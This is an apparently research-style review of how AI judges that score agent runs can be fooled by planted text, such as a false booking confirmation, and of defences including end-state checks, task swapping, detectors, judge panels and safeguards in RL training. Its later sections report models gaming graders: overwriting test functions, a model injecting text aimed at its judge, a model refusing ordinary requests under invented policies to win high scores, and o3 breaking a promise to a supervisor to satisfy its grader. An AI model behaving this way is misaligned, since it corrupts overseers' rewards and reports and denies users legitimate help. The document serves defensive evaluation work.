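None of these tests included text planted to mislead the verifier, and the attested label wouldn't always protect against it. When VeriCUA has only a recording, a screenshot taken after the agent's action counts as attested evidence, so the hotel's false confirmation page would count too. When VeriCUA can access the machine, a screenshot alone doesn't count, but a stored file does, even if the agent wrote false content into it. A builder would need to add a label showing who could have written each source.

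When a verifier checks the environment also matters. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), the verifier starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the run, and can return a verdict immediately if that evidence seems clear. The judge in another system, also called *VeriCUA* (2026), requests a check of the live environment only if the existing evidence leaves the outcome open. Both designs save work, but a convincing false page could lead either judge to return a verdict without a check of the reservation record. The check should be mandatory for claims that an interested party could fake.

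The more thorough approach is slower and uses more tokens. On the phone tasks, Sun and colleagues' verifier used about 39,000 tokens and took 97 seconds per run, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the model-written program.

### Using a program instead of a judge

If the builder knows exactly what the end state should be, an ordinary program can check it without reading any prose, so a sentence addressed to a judge has no effect on the check. In the hotel example, the program could look for one new reservation with the right name, dates and price.

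*OpenComputer* (2026), a set of software environments for testing agents, compared an LLM judge with programs that check the application's state, using 120 runs that people had also assessed. The programs agreed with the human verdict on 113 runs, and the judge agreed with it on 95. The judge often had to infer the result from partial views, while the programs could read the exact state of the application.

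Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, chose a rule-based verifier over an LLM judge partly because planted text could influence the judge. They also wanted a method that doesn't vary with the wording of a prompt, and that others can rerun and audit without paying for a commercial model. Their benchmark, CarryoverBench, uses 101 attack tasks to test whether a malicious instruction that an agent stores in its memory or schedule takes effect in later sessions. The verifier has a list of markers for each attack, such as the address that stolen data would go to, and a classification of the agent's tools by what they do.

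Checking the environment with rules works well here because the researchers planted the attacks and know what to look for. The rules include alternative forms of each address, but they could still miss an agent that caused the same harm in an unexpected way. Someone reviewing real customer requests doesn't have a prepared list of what to look for in each task.

Programs can also be wrong. In the OSWorld test, Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of their verifier's 28 apparent wrong passes to errors in the benchmark's official checks. Their own model-written programs also sometimes looked for data in the wrong place, particularly in scientific software. A builder should therefore test each program on known successes and known failures, as they would test a judge.

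Some methods resemble an end-state check but don't read the state from the environment. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes a benchmark without a full database behind it, in which a model infers the final state from the trajectory and a judge compares it with the expected result. This makes new tests easier to build, but the inferred state isn't independent evidence, because it comes from the trajectory. After reading the false confirmation page, the model might well infer that the reservation exists.

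### What end-state checks miss

Checking the end state doesn't show how the agent reached it. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined successful runs by three models on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They found that 27% to 78% of the successes contained hidden violations, such as breaking a company's rules, inventing a policy or misreporting data. When they counted only runs without violations, no model succeeded in all four attempts on more than 24% of tasks.

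These percentages come from an LLM judge, GPT-5, so they include its mistakes. They also combine serious problems with less serious ones, such as leaving a user's question unanswered. Violation rates depend heavily on how strictly a builder defines a violation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by agents, looked at runs with perfect scores on tau2-bench. In 128 of 140 Claude runs, the agent sent the user a message and called a tool in the same turn, which the rules prohibited. Breaking that rule is much less serious than issuing a refund without checking the customer's identity.

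A correct answer can also rest on evidence the agent shouldn't have used, or on no evidence at all. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for checking agents by fixed rules, gives the example of an agent that reports that no incident review exists, though it never searched where reviews are stored. Even if the report is correct, the agent had no basis for it. A program can catch this by checking the log for the required search.

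A check can also look at the wrong object. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, describes a web task in which the page looks right but the agent has changed the wrong account. It recommends, where possible, fixing the goal, the identity of the environment and the source of each measurement before the run. In the hotel example, a program should look for this user's reservation, not just any new one.

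A failed end state doesn't always mean that the agent behaved badly. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of web agents, describes a lodging task in which the agent found the right property and reached the "Confirm and pay" page. It stopped there because its developers had trained it not to enter personal and payment details. The standard check correctly recorded that there was no booking, but the researchers gave the agent separate credit for doing everything it was allowed to do.

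Rules are least useful for assessing qualities such as whether an email is polite or a summary covers the important points. Cao and colleagues therefore needed an LLM judge for most of their criteria, and text embedded in tool outputs can mislead such a judge. A builder can limit that risk by requiring a run to pass both the program and the judge. If embedded text persuades the judge to pass the hotel run, the run still fails because the program found no reservation. Misleading text could still make the judge fail a good run, and the program could wrongly fail a run that the judge passed, so a person should review a sample of the disagreements.

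### Checking claims in a separate step

When no database or program is available, a separate model call can compare individual claims with the rest of the evidence. Liu and Gao tested this on code auditors given false notes about security checks, after instructions in the audit prompt proved unreliable. Those instructions, which presented the notes as claims to verify, raised accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the main set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on a fresh set, a difference that could be due to chance.

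In the separate step, a model received the code and the numbered claims. It had to mark each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear and quote the code that supported its verdict. The auditor then received the confirmed claims, the unclear claims labeled as such, and a list of the refuted claims.

Liu and Gao settled on this method before testing it on 300 unseen pairs of functions. These are the results for the 141 flawed functions that came with false assurances:

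| Model | Flaws found, ordinary notes | Flaws found, checked notes | Gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 54% | 66% | 23 / 6 |
| qwen-plus | 78% | 84% | 15 / 7 |

The 12-point gain for deepseek-chat was statistically significant (p = 0.002), and its accuracy with true notes didn't fall. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The share of flaws qwen-plus found with true notes also fell by 5 percentage points, though that difference wasn't significant either. The method is promising, but two models are too few to assume it will help another judge.

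Telling the auditor which claims were false seems to help more than silently removing them. In an earlier comparison, showing the refuted claims raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 13 points, while removing them raised it by 6. For the hotel run, it might therefore be better to tell the judge that the reservation record contradicts the confirmation page than to delete the page.

A separate call that reads only the hotel trajectory should still mark the reservation as unclear. Only a new source can resolve the uncertainty. Each extra call also adds cost.

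### New text from the judge's own tools

A judge that can open files, query databases or browse the web receives new tool outputs, and some may contain embedded text. For example, a reservation record might include a guest's comment, and a file on the agent's computer might contain text the agent wrote.

Giving a judge tools also increases the harm an injected instruction can do. A judge without tools can only return a wrong verdict, but a judge that can run commands might also delete a file or send data to a stranger. The verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling* can run shell commands and Python programs and operate the computer, so it needs the same protection as any other agent. MemSecBench avoids this problem by giving its judge a fixed package of evidence and instructing it not to browse or call tools, but the judge then can't look for evidence that the package lacks.

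Sun and colleagues restrict their verifier to approved read-only operations when it inspects a machine, and the software rejects arguments that might contain other commands. It also compares the stored data before and after the checks to detect changes. Code evaluates simpler conditions, such as whether a number matches, so a model doesn't read the file's text for those checks. Questions about meaning still go to a model, which can be misled.

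Their verifier also inspects the environment before it writes the requirements. This helps it find the right files, but text in the environment could then influence what counts as success. The instructions allow only requirements that follow from the user's request, though a model might not always obey them. In the hotel example, it would be safer to write the requirements from the request alone, then let the judge look for where the booking system keeps its records.

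## Noticing when a verdict depends on suspect text

Often nobody can query the hotel's database to check what happened, so the builder has only a trajectory and a verdict that may be wrong. Tests on runs with known outcomes show how often text misleads a judge, but not whether it misled the judge in this run. The builder can still change something in the judge's input that ought to change the verdict, then check whether the verdict changes.

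### Judging the answer against a wrong reference

Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, did this for judges that compare a short answer with a reference answer. They were looking for blind attacks, in which the verdict no longer depends on the reference. For a question q, a submitted answer s and any two references a₁ and a₂, a blind attack gives

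P(pass | q, s, a₁) = P(pass | q, s, a₂)

An honest correct answer should behave differently, passing against the true reference and failing against a false one. The method has four steps:

1. The judge compares the answer with the true reference.
2. A model writes a false reference that has nothing to do with the true one. For a question about a singer's backing group, "The Athenians" might become "Penguin".
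3. The judge assesses the same answer again, with instructions to treat the false reference as certainly correct.
4. Software combines the two verdicts.

| Against the true reference | Against the false reference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Correct answer |
| Pass | Pass | Attack |
| Fail | Either | Wrong answer |

The researchers took 600 questions from six datasets. Their attack was to submit the question itself, slightly reworded, instead of an answer. These are the numbers that each judge accepted as correct, out of 600 attacks and 600 correct answers:

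| Judge | Attacks, first verdict only | Attacks, both verdicts | Correct answers, first verdict only | Correct answers, both verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 599 | 1 | 591 | 591 |
| GPT-4o | 575 | 2 | 587 | 568 |
| GPT-4o mini | 589 | 1 | 586 | 571 |
| Gemma 12B | 481 | 15 | 585 | 555 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 371 | 127 | 541 | 524 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 523 | 33 | 536 | 121 |

The method only works if the judge can reason from a false premise. Llama couldn't, and it lost most of its correct answers because of the second verdict.

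The stronger models' good results are largely due to the prompts. The first prompt told the judge to pass an input that "aligns with the question", which a reworded question does. The second explicitly told it to pass an input that rephrased the question. So the judges may have passed the attacks both times because they were following instructions rather than being manipulated by the text. Liu and colleagues left direct orders out of the main experiment because modern models had mostly resisted them in early trials. The texts that Gros and Gleave's searches found for maths judges would be a better test.

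### Swapping the task

A trajectory judge may have no reference answer, but it always has a task, which the builder could change to test the judge. The builder could keep the hotel trajectory but tell the judge that the user had asked for a rental car. Nothing in the run could satisfy that request, so if the judge still passed the trajectory, that would suggest that something in the record produces a pass whatever the task is.

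This is what one would expect for different versions of the page at step 4, if the judge passes the run on the real task:

| Page at step 4 | Verdict on the rental car | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the judge to record a success | Probably pass | Suspect text |
| States only that the task is complete and all checks passed | Could be either | Unclear |
| Falsely states that the hotel reservation is confirmed | Fail | Looks like a real success |
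| Truthfully states that the hotel reservation is confirmed | Fail | Real success |

The swap can't distinguish between the last two cases, because the false confirmation supports only the hotel task. It checks for orders and very general assurances.

It also works best against the strongest text. Suppose an order makes the judge pass any run with probability f, independently each time. The order gets past the real task and k swapped tasks with probability

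f(1 − f)ᵏ

With one swapped task, an order that works 90% of the time gets past the check 9% of the time, and one that works half the time gets past it 25% of the time. Using three swapped tasks lowers the second figure to about 6%. An attacker who knows about the check could also write text that takes effect only when the task mentions hotels.

Choosing the swapped task takes some care. If the swapped task is to rent a car but the agent's reasoning keeps mentioning hotel rooms, the judge may reject the trajectory even though an instruction in the tool output would have swayed it on the real task. If the swapped task is too similar to the real one, such as booking three nights instead of two, a careless judge may pass the trajectory without being manipulated.

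No published study appears to have tested task swapping on judges of agents' success. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) comes closest, evaluating guardrails that look for screenshot text that diverges from the user's instruction. After a guardrail gives a correct verdict, the test makes either the instruction or the screenshot harmless and checks whether the verdict changes. This measures how good the guardrail is but doesn't check live verdicts. MELON, a related defence for agents, compares the agent's next action with and without the user's task. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) explains that MELON relies on a hijacked agent's next action being predictable from tool outputs alone.

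### Removing the suspect text

The builder can also keep the task unchanged, delete a suspicious passage and ask for a new verdict. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) protects agents in a similar way. Before each tool call, it reruns the agent's last step with the same history, but with the tool outputs rewritten to weaken any instructions and keep the information. The call goes ahead only if the agent still proposes roughly the same one. None of the fixed attacks tested succeeded. Attackers who knew the defence and could keep revising their text succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against the other defences. The method roughly doubled token use.

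This approach doesn't carry over neatly to judges. An agent's reason for acting usually comes from the user's request, so a legitimate action survives when the tool outputs lose their influence. A judge's reason for passing a run comes from the tool outputs, so a legitimate pass may not survive. He et al. also exclude attacks that affect only what a model writes, such as a biased paper review, and this exclusion would cover attacks on a judge's verdict.

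The hotel example shows the difficulty. Here the builder deletes the confirmation page from two runs:

| Run | Verdict with the page | Verdict without it | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank declined the card and the confirmation is false | Pass | Fail | The misleading statement is gone and the refusal remains |
| The bank accepted the card and the confirmation is true | Pass | Fail | The best evidence of the booking is gone |

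If deleting a page changes a pass to a fail, this shows only that the pass depended on the page, because the verdict can change this way whether the page held real evidence or misleading text. The test is more informative when the builder can delete only text that contains no evidence. For example, if the page has both a confirmation and a sentence telling the judge to record a success, the builder can delete just that sentence, and a pass based on the confirmation should remain. When the suspect passage is a statement of fact, a changed verdict shows the builder which fact to check elsewhere.

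If the verdict stays the same after the builder removes the suspect text from the tool output, the text may still have influenced it. The agent's final reply repeats what the page claimed, and the judge may pass the run because of that reply, so the builder has to remove every copy of the claim.

Verdicts also change when misleading text isn't the cause. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared models' verdicts on security alerts with and without planted instructions, and reports a background rate of about 10% changed verdicts. Suppose misleading text caused 20 of a judge's 1,000 passes, and removing it reverses all 20. If 10% of the other 980 passes also change, misleading text accounts for only 20 of the 118 changed verdicts, or 17%.

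Rerunning the judge on identical input may not fix this. In the same study, doing so gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts, which suggests that small differences in the input cause much of the instability. Deleting a harmless passage of similar length is a better control. If that also changes the verdict, the verdict is unstable for this run.

### What injection detectors catch

To find passages worth removing, a builder might use an injection detector, usually a small classifier that scores how much a text resembles an injected instruction. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen of them on tool outputs from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and tau-bench, and on BIPIA, a benchmark with instructions planted in emails, tables and code. These are the shares of injections that four of the detectors caught when set to flag 1% of the harmless texts:

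| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | tau-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which helps explain its score on BIPIA. The detectors seem to work on text in the format they were trained on, so a builder should test them on tool outputs from their own agent.

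At their default settings, the detectors flagged anywhere from none to more than 90% of harmless tool outputs. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message that a password had been updated. This is a serious problem for a judge, because short confirmations are often its best evidence. Software that deleted everything a detector flagged could turn successful runs into failures. Even a false alarm rate of 1% adds up over a long trajectory. With 30 harmless outputs and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is

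1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

A flag is therefore a better reason to judge the run again than to delete the text permanently.

Detectors can also miss instructions that sound harmless. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) placed such instructions inside ordinary documents, and three detectors gave them average scores of 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. A polite request to record a booking as complete might be just as easy to miss.

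False statements are even harder to detect. "Your reservation is confirmed" reads the same whether or not it is true. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which studies false memories planted in agents, points out that a scanner can check a text's wording and structure but not whether it is true. Some detectors are designed in a way that prevents them from catching false claims. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) gives the example of DataSentinel, which adds its own instruction and flags any text that overrides it. A false claim doesn't override that instruction, so DataSentinel doesn't flag it.

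A detector that reads the whole trajectory has more evidence to use. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a small model, DriftNet, to recognize when an agent starts serving an attacker. It caught 763 of 775 hijacked runs and wrongly flagged 14 of 947 others. The data were synthetic, with no more than 11 steps per run, and nobody tried to evade the detector.

DriftNet depends on a change in the agent's behaviour, though, and text aimed at the judge needn't change what the agent does. The researchers trained DriftNet not to flag runs in which the agent ignored an injection, and it flagged none of the 218 such runs in the test. It would probably treat a run containing an order to the judge the same way. DriftNet also labels individual steps, and someone building a judge might find its label for an ignored injection more useful than its overall verdict.

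### Panels of judges

Several judges can vote on the same run. Suppose misleading text fools each of three judges 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

If the same 30% of runs fool all three judges, the majority is also wrong 30% of the time, and the extra judges don't help. Voting can also raise the error rate. If the text fools each judge 60% of the time, the majority of three independent judges is wrong 64.8% of the time.

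*VisualMontage* (2026) reported a similar effect in vision models misled by sequences of genuine images. Majority voting raised their rate of accepting the false conclusion from 73.6% to 79.2% and corrected fewer than 4% of the initial mistakes.

Real judges fall between independence and complete agreement. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel of n is worth from ρ, the average correlation between the judges' errors:

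n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two replies. Each was right more than 90% of the time on one dataset, but their errors were correlated (ρ = 0.56), so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies didn't help much, since they shared errors about as often as three Gemini models did.

Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But on that dataset, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models above. On a second dataset, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

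Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern with nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was about as informative as two independent judges, and its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Both studies measured ordinary mistakes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports results under attack. Attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against the small model Gemma 3 4B alone, but only 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models. Gemma was the most vulnerable model in the study, however, so a single better judge might have achieved part of this reduction. Attacks written for one open model also worked on another up to 62.6% of the time, which limits how independent a panel of such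 models can be.

Asking one model several times is a weaker option. The three-vote judge that Mohammadi tested took three times as long per run, without a measurable gain. The majority vote missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases all three votes were wrong.

A stricter rule would pass a run only if every judge passes it. With three independent judges, each fooled 30% of the time, this cuts wrong passes to 2.7%. But if each judge also wrongly fails 10% of successful runs, the panel fails 27% of them. And if the judges' errors always coincide, wrong passes stay at 30%. Giving the judges different evidence may make their errors more independent than adding models would. For example, one judge could read the web pages while another reads only the payment records.

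### What to do when verdicts disagree

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of injection detection, used a judge model to assess whether models had obeyed planted instructions. The judge assessed each case twice, under different criteria. A case went to an adjudicator if the verdicts differed, if either was unclear or had a stated confidence below 0.8, or if a program found that the judge had misquoted the evidence. Of 4,000 cases, 645 went to the adjudicator, which read the original case and both assessments, then made its own decision instead of counting votes.

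This catches careless judging, but an adjudicator that reads the same false confirmation page can make the same mistake. If the disagreement is about whether the hotel has a reservation, it is best to check the end state. If that isn't possible, a person can review the run, but they need to see the bank's refusal as well as the confirmation page, because the confirmation alone could mislead them too.

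If 16% of runs need review, as in that study, a company with 1,000 runs a day would have 160 to check daily. It might start with those where a wrong pass would cost a customer money.

A benchmark can withhold a run's score when the verdict depends on suspect text, but it should publish how many scores it withheld. If 600 of 1,000 runs pass, 350 fail and 50 remain undecided, the agent's success rate is between 60% and 65%. Leaving out the undecided runs would give about 63%, but an agent could then raise its score by making its failures look suspicious. Counting undecided runs as failures removes that incentive, but it lets an outsider, such as a rival hotel in a booking task, turn a successful run into a failure by planting suspicious text on its own page.

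Agreement among judges doesn't prove the verdict correct either, since the same page may have misled all of them. A builder should therefore also send a random sample of unanimous passes for an end-state check or human review.

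## When the judge's score is used to train the agent

When a judge supplies the rewards in reinforcement learning, occasional wrong passes can become frequent, because the agent learns to repeat whatever led to them. This can happen even if the agent's reasoning never mentions a judge.

### How a wrong pass changes the agent

Many developers train with group-relative rewards, a method called GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the training software compares each run's reward with the others in the group. If rᵢ is the reward for run i, m the group's average reward and s the standard deviation, the run's advantage is

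Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Training makes the actions in a run more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose an agent tries to book the hotel eight times and succeeds twice. The judge gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If it judges every run correctly, the mean score m is 0.25 and the standard deviation s is 0.43. Now suppose three of the six failed runs load a page that makes the judge pass them. Five of the eight runs then score 1, so m is 0.625 and s is 0.48.

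| Runs | Advantage with correct verdicts | Advantage when the page misleads the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 successes | +1.73 | +0.77 |
| 3 failures that load the page | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| 3 other failures | −0.58 | −1.29 |

The three misjudged failures now count as much as the real bookings and outnumber them. The other failures fare worse than before, including any run in which the agent honestly reported that the bank had declined the card.

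In versions of the method that don't divide by s, the successes and the misjudged failures both get +0.375, so the problem remains. If the agent eventually loads the page in every run, the judge passes all eight and every advantage is zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, points out that groups with equal rewards provide no training signal. The judge's rewards would then not push the agent back towards booking rooms.

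The page doesn't have to appear in many runs at first. If 1% of runs load it, 1,000 tasks with eight attempts each would include about 80 such runs.

### Why random errors do less harm

A judge that makes mistakes at random can still train a good agent. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show mathematically that the direction of learning depends on

J = share of successes passed − share of failures passed

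If J is above zero, random errors slow learning but don't reverse it. In the hotel example, the judge passes both successes and half of the failures, so J is 0.5. The average advantage of the six failures is −0.26, well below the +0.77 of the successes. If the judge passed failures at random, the agent would still learn to book rooms. But the page makes the judge pass the same kind of failure every time, so those failures get the same advantage as the successes, which the average doesn't show.

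In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error by training small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Random errors in the checker only delayed learning. The researchers then made the checker accept any answer containing a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and collapsed to 0.6% when it was "python". In the last case, the model had learned to write Python-like code and then give an arbitrary number.

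To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would have received from a correct checker. Common triggers tended to cause a collapse if this figure was negative and a stall if it was positive. For the hotel page it is −0.58, because only failed runs load it. If one of the two successes also loaded it, the figure would be about zero:

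(1.73 − 3 × 0.58) / 4 ≈ 0

So a misleading page that only failing agents reach may do more damage than one that successful agents also visit.

A low false positive rate before training is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train with. In one comparison, a checker that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct value did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start.

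### Finding misleading text and writing it

An agent can come to rely on misleading text in two ways, and they need different remedies.

The agent can gradually learn to favour pages that already contain text that misleads the judge, like the false confirmation in the hotel run. If the builder removes those pages from the training environment, the judge should stop passing runs that relied on them, and further training can weaken the habit.

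An agent can also learn to write misleading text itself, in a file or a program's printed output. It can do this in any task that lets it write files or run code, so removing a web page that contains such text doesn't prevent it. The remedy here is to record what the agent wrote and label it for the judge.

An agent can develop either habit without intending to. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview that tried a prompt injection on its judge called the attempt an injection in its reasoning, but training can reinforce the same kind of text when it first appears by accident.

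Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, provide some evidence about the second habit. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on coding tasks in which it could cheat by rewriting the function that ran its tests. An LLM judge read each answer, and the model lost reward if the judge flagged it as cheating. These are the shares of cheating answers with three features:

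| Feature of the answer | Trained without the judge | Trained with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation after the code | 5% | 29% |
| Code that prints labelled test cases | 5% | 21% |
| Code that prints "All tests passed!" | 0% | 2% |

The judge missed cheating slightly more often when these features were present, but the correlations were very weak, between −0.03 and −0.04. The judge also read the code rather than its output, so it did not see the printed messages as tool outputs. The results show that training against a judge can make reassuring text more common, but they don't show that this text explains most of the judge's mistakes.

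### Training with reasoning judges

If the weakness lies in the judge, a builder might try one that reasons before scoring. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) tested this for models that follow general written instructions.

The researchers used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the larger model's reasoning. The researchers then used each judge to train three models for up to 1,200 steps. Both that judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the trained models' answers to instructions they hadn't seen in training.

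| Type of training judge | Score from the training judge | Score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Rose to the maximum or close to it | Rose at first, then fell sharply |
| Reasoning, 4 or 8 billion parameters | Rose close to the maximum | Also rose to a high level |

The gap between the two scores exposed the problem with the judges that didn't reason. Larger judges delayed the problem but didn't prevent it. The gap nearly disappeared with the reasoning judges, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that this wasn't the success it appeared to be.

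One of the trained models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, learned to refuse ordinary requests. It claimed that a policy forbade them, marked the end of its reply, added an assessment praising the refusal, and invented a policy to match the request. The researchers read 100 answers and found this strategy in all of them. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave these refusals high scores even though its instructions contained rules against such tricks, and several attempts to strengthen the instructions failed.

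The strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Training with judges that compared answers instead of scoring them one by one didn't solve the problem either. A model trained with a reasoning judge of this kind learned to invent extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 often treated these as if the user had set them.

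Ordinary tests barely distinguished a reasoning judge from a judge without reasoning. Their scores for agreement with gpt-oss-120b were 89 and 88, where 100 is perfect agreement. But after long training, gpt-oss-120b gave high ratings only to models trained with the reasoning judge.

The study did not involve tools or trajectories, and the misleading text was in the answer itself. A trajectory judge has other evidence that might expose a false claim, but an agent with tools also has more places to put false claims.

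### Whether training makes models side with the grader

The models in that study may have found their strategy by trial and error, but a model that works out what its grader rewards could find one faster. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to follow their grader's preferences when these conflict with those of users or developers.

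They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

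| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, while their preferences among those three changed much less.

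Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests were also more sensitive to the grader. In one test of coding style, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 points on average, while a version whose training led it to cheat shifted by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The evidence for a trend during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs about its grader. Neither Højmark and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested misleading text in tool outputs. Their results make it plausible that an agent would learn to write such text for its judge, but don't show how often this happens. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of judging errors in long agent tasks.

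### Precautions and what they cost

If the reward came from the hotel's database, the three failed runs would keep their advantage of −0.58 no matter which page they loaded. But each task needs its own check, and the agent must not be able to change it. Wong and colleagues' model got its main reward from software tests, and it cheated by overwriting the function that ran them.

A builder who can't check every run can still check some of them. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct checker at every tenth training step, the training runs that would have stalled mostly recovered. Preventing a collapse required a correct checker at every second step, and in most cases the model kept producing the trigger alongside its correct work. A builder can also use a judge that inspects the live environment before giving a reward. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that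 operate apps and websites, describes such systems but identifies keeping judges robust during long training as an open problem.

A second judge can help, but a different model that reads the same text may share the first judge's weaknesses. In three of Wong and colleagues' training runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%, although the model had never trained against them. For the hotel, the second judge could read the payment records instead of the web pages. The second judge's verdicts should stay out of the reward, or the agent may learn to mislead it as well. If the first judge's pass rate climbs from 25% to 60% while the second judge's stays at 25%, the builder has a reason to pause training. Extra judges need a lot of computing power. Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run their reasoning judges as to train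 the model.

People should also read some of the highest-scoring runs, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the false refusals. If the judge gives only pass or fail, they can sample passed runs from tasks where the pass rate has suddenly risen. They should repeat these audits during training. In Liu and colleagues' study, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, so an early audit could have missed the strategy. A small sample can also miss a new trick. If 2% of passed runs contain one, someone who reads 50 of them has a 36% chance of seeing no examples.

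The builder can also discard runs that contain suspect text. Without the three misjudged failures, the hotel group has two successes with an advantage of +1.22 and three failures with −0.82, so training again favours real bookings. But if a detector flags every confirmation page, the builder also discards the two successes. The remaining three runs all have a reward of zero, so the agent learns nothing from the group. A discarded failure also gets no negative advantage, so an agent could learn to make its failures look suspicious.

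Penalizing flagged runs avoids that incentive, but it rewards the agent for text that the detector misses. Wong and colleagues compared discarding flagged runs with penalizing them. When the detector was an LLM judge, discarding was no better than penalizing. When the detector read the model's internal activity, discarding stopped the model from learning to disguise that activity, but some models still cheated in ways the detector had missed from the start. Heavier penalties suppressed more cheating, but under the harshest setting, 40% of training runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers.

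Including easier tasks made the model less likely to learn to cheat. Without monitoring, it learned to cheat in every training run on hard problems, but in only 60% of runs on a set that included easier ones. It also solved about four percentage points more of the test problems after training on the easier set. Training can reinforce real successes when an agent can already book some rooms, but an agent that almost always fails may get most of its reward from the judge's mistakes.
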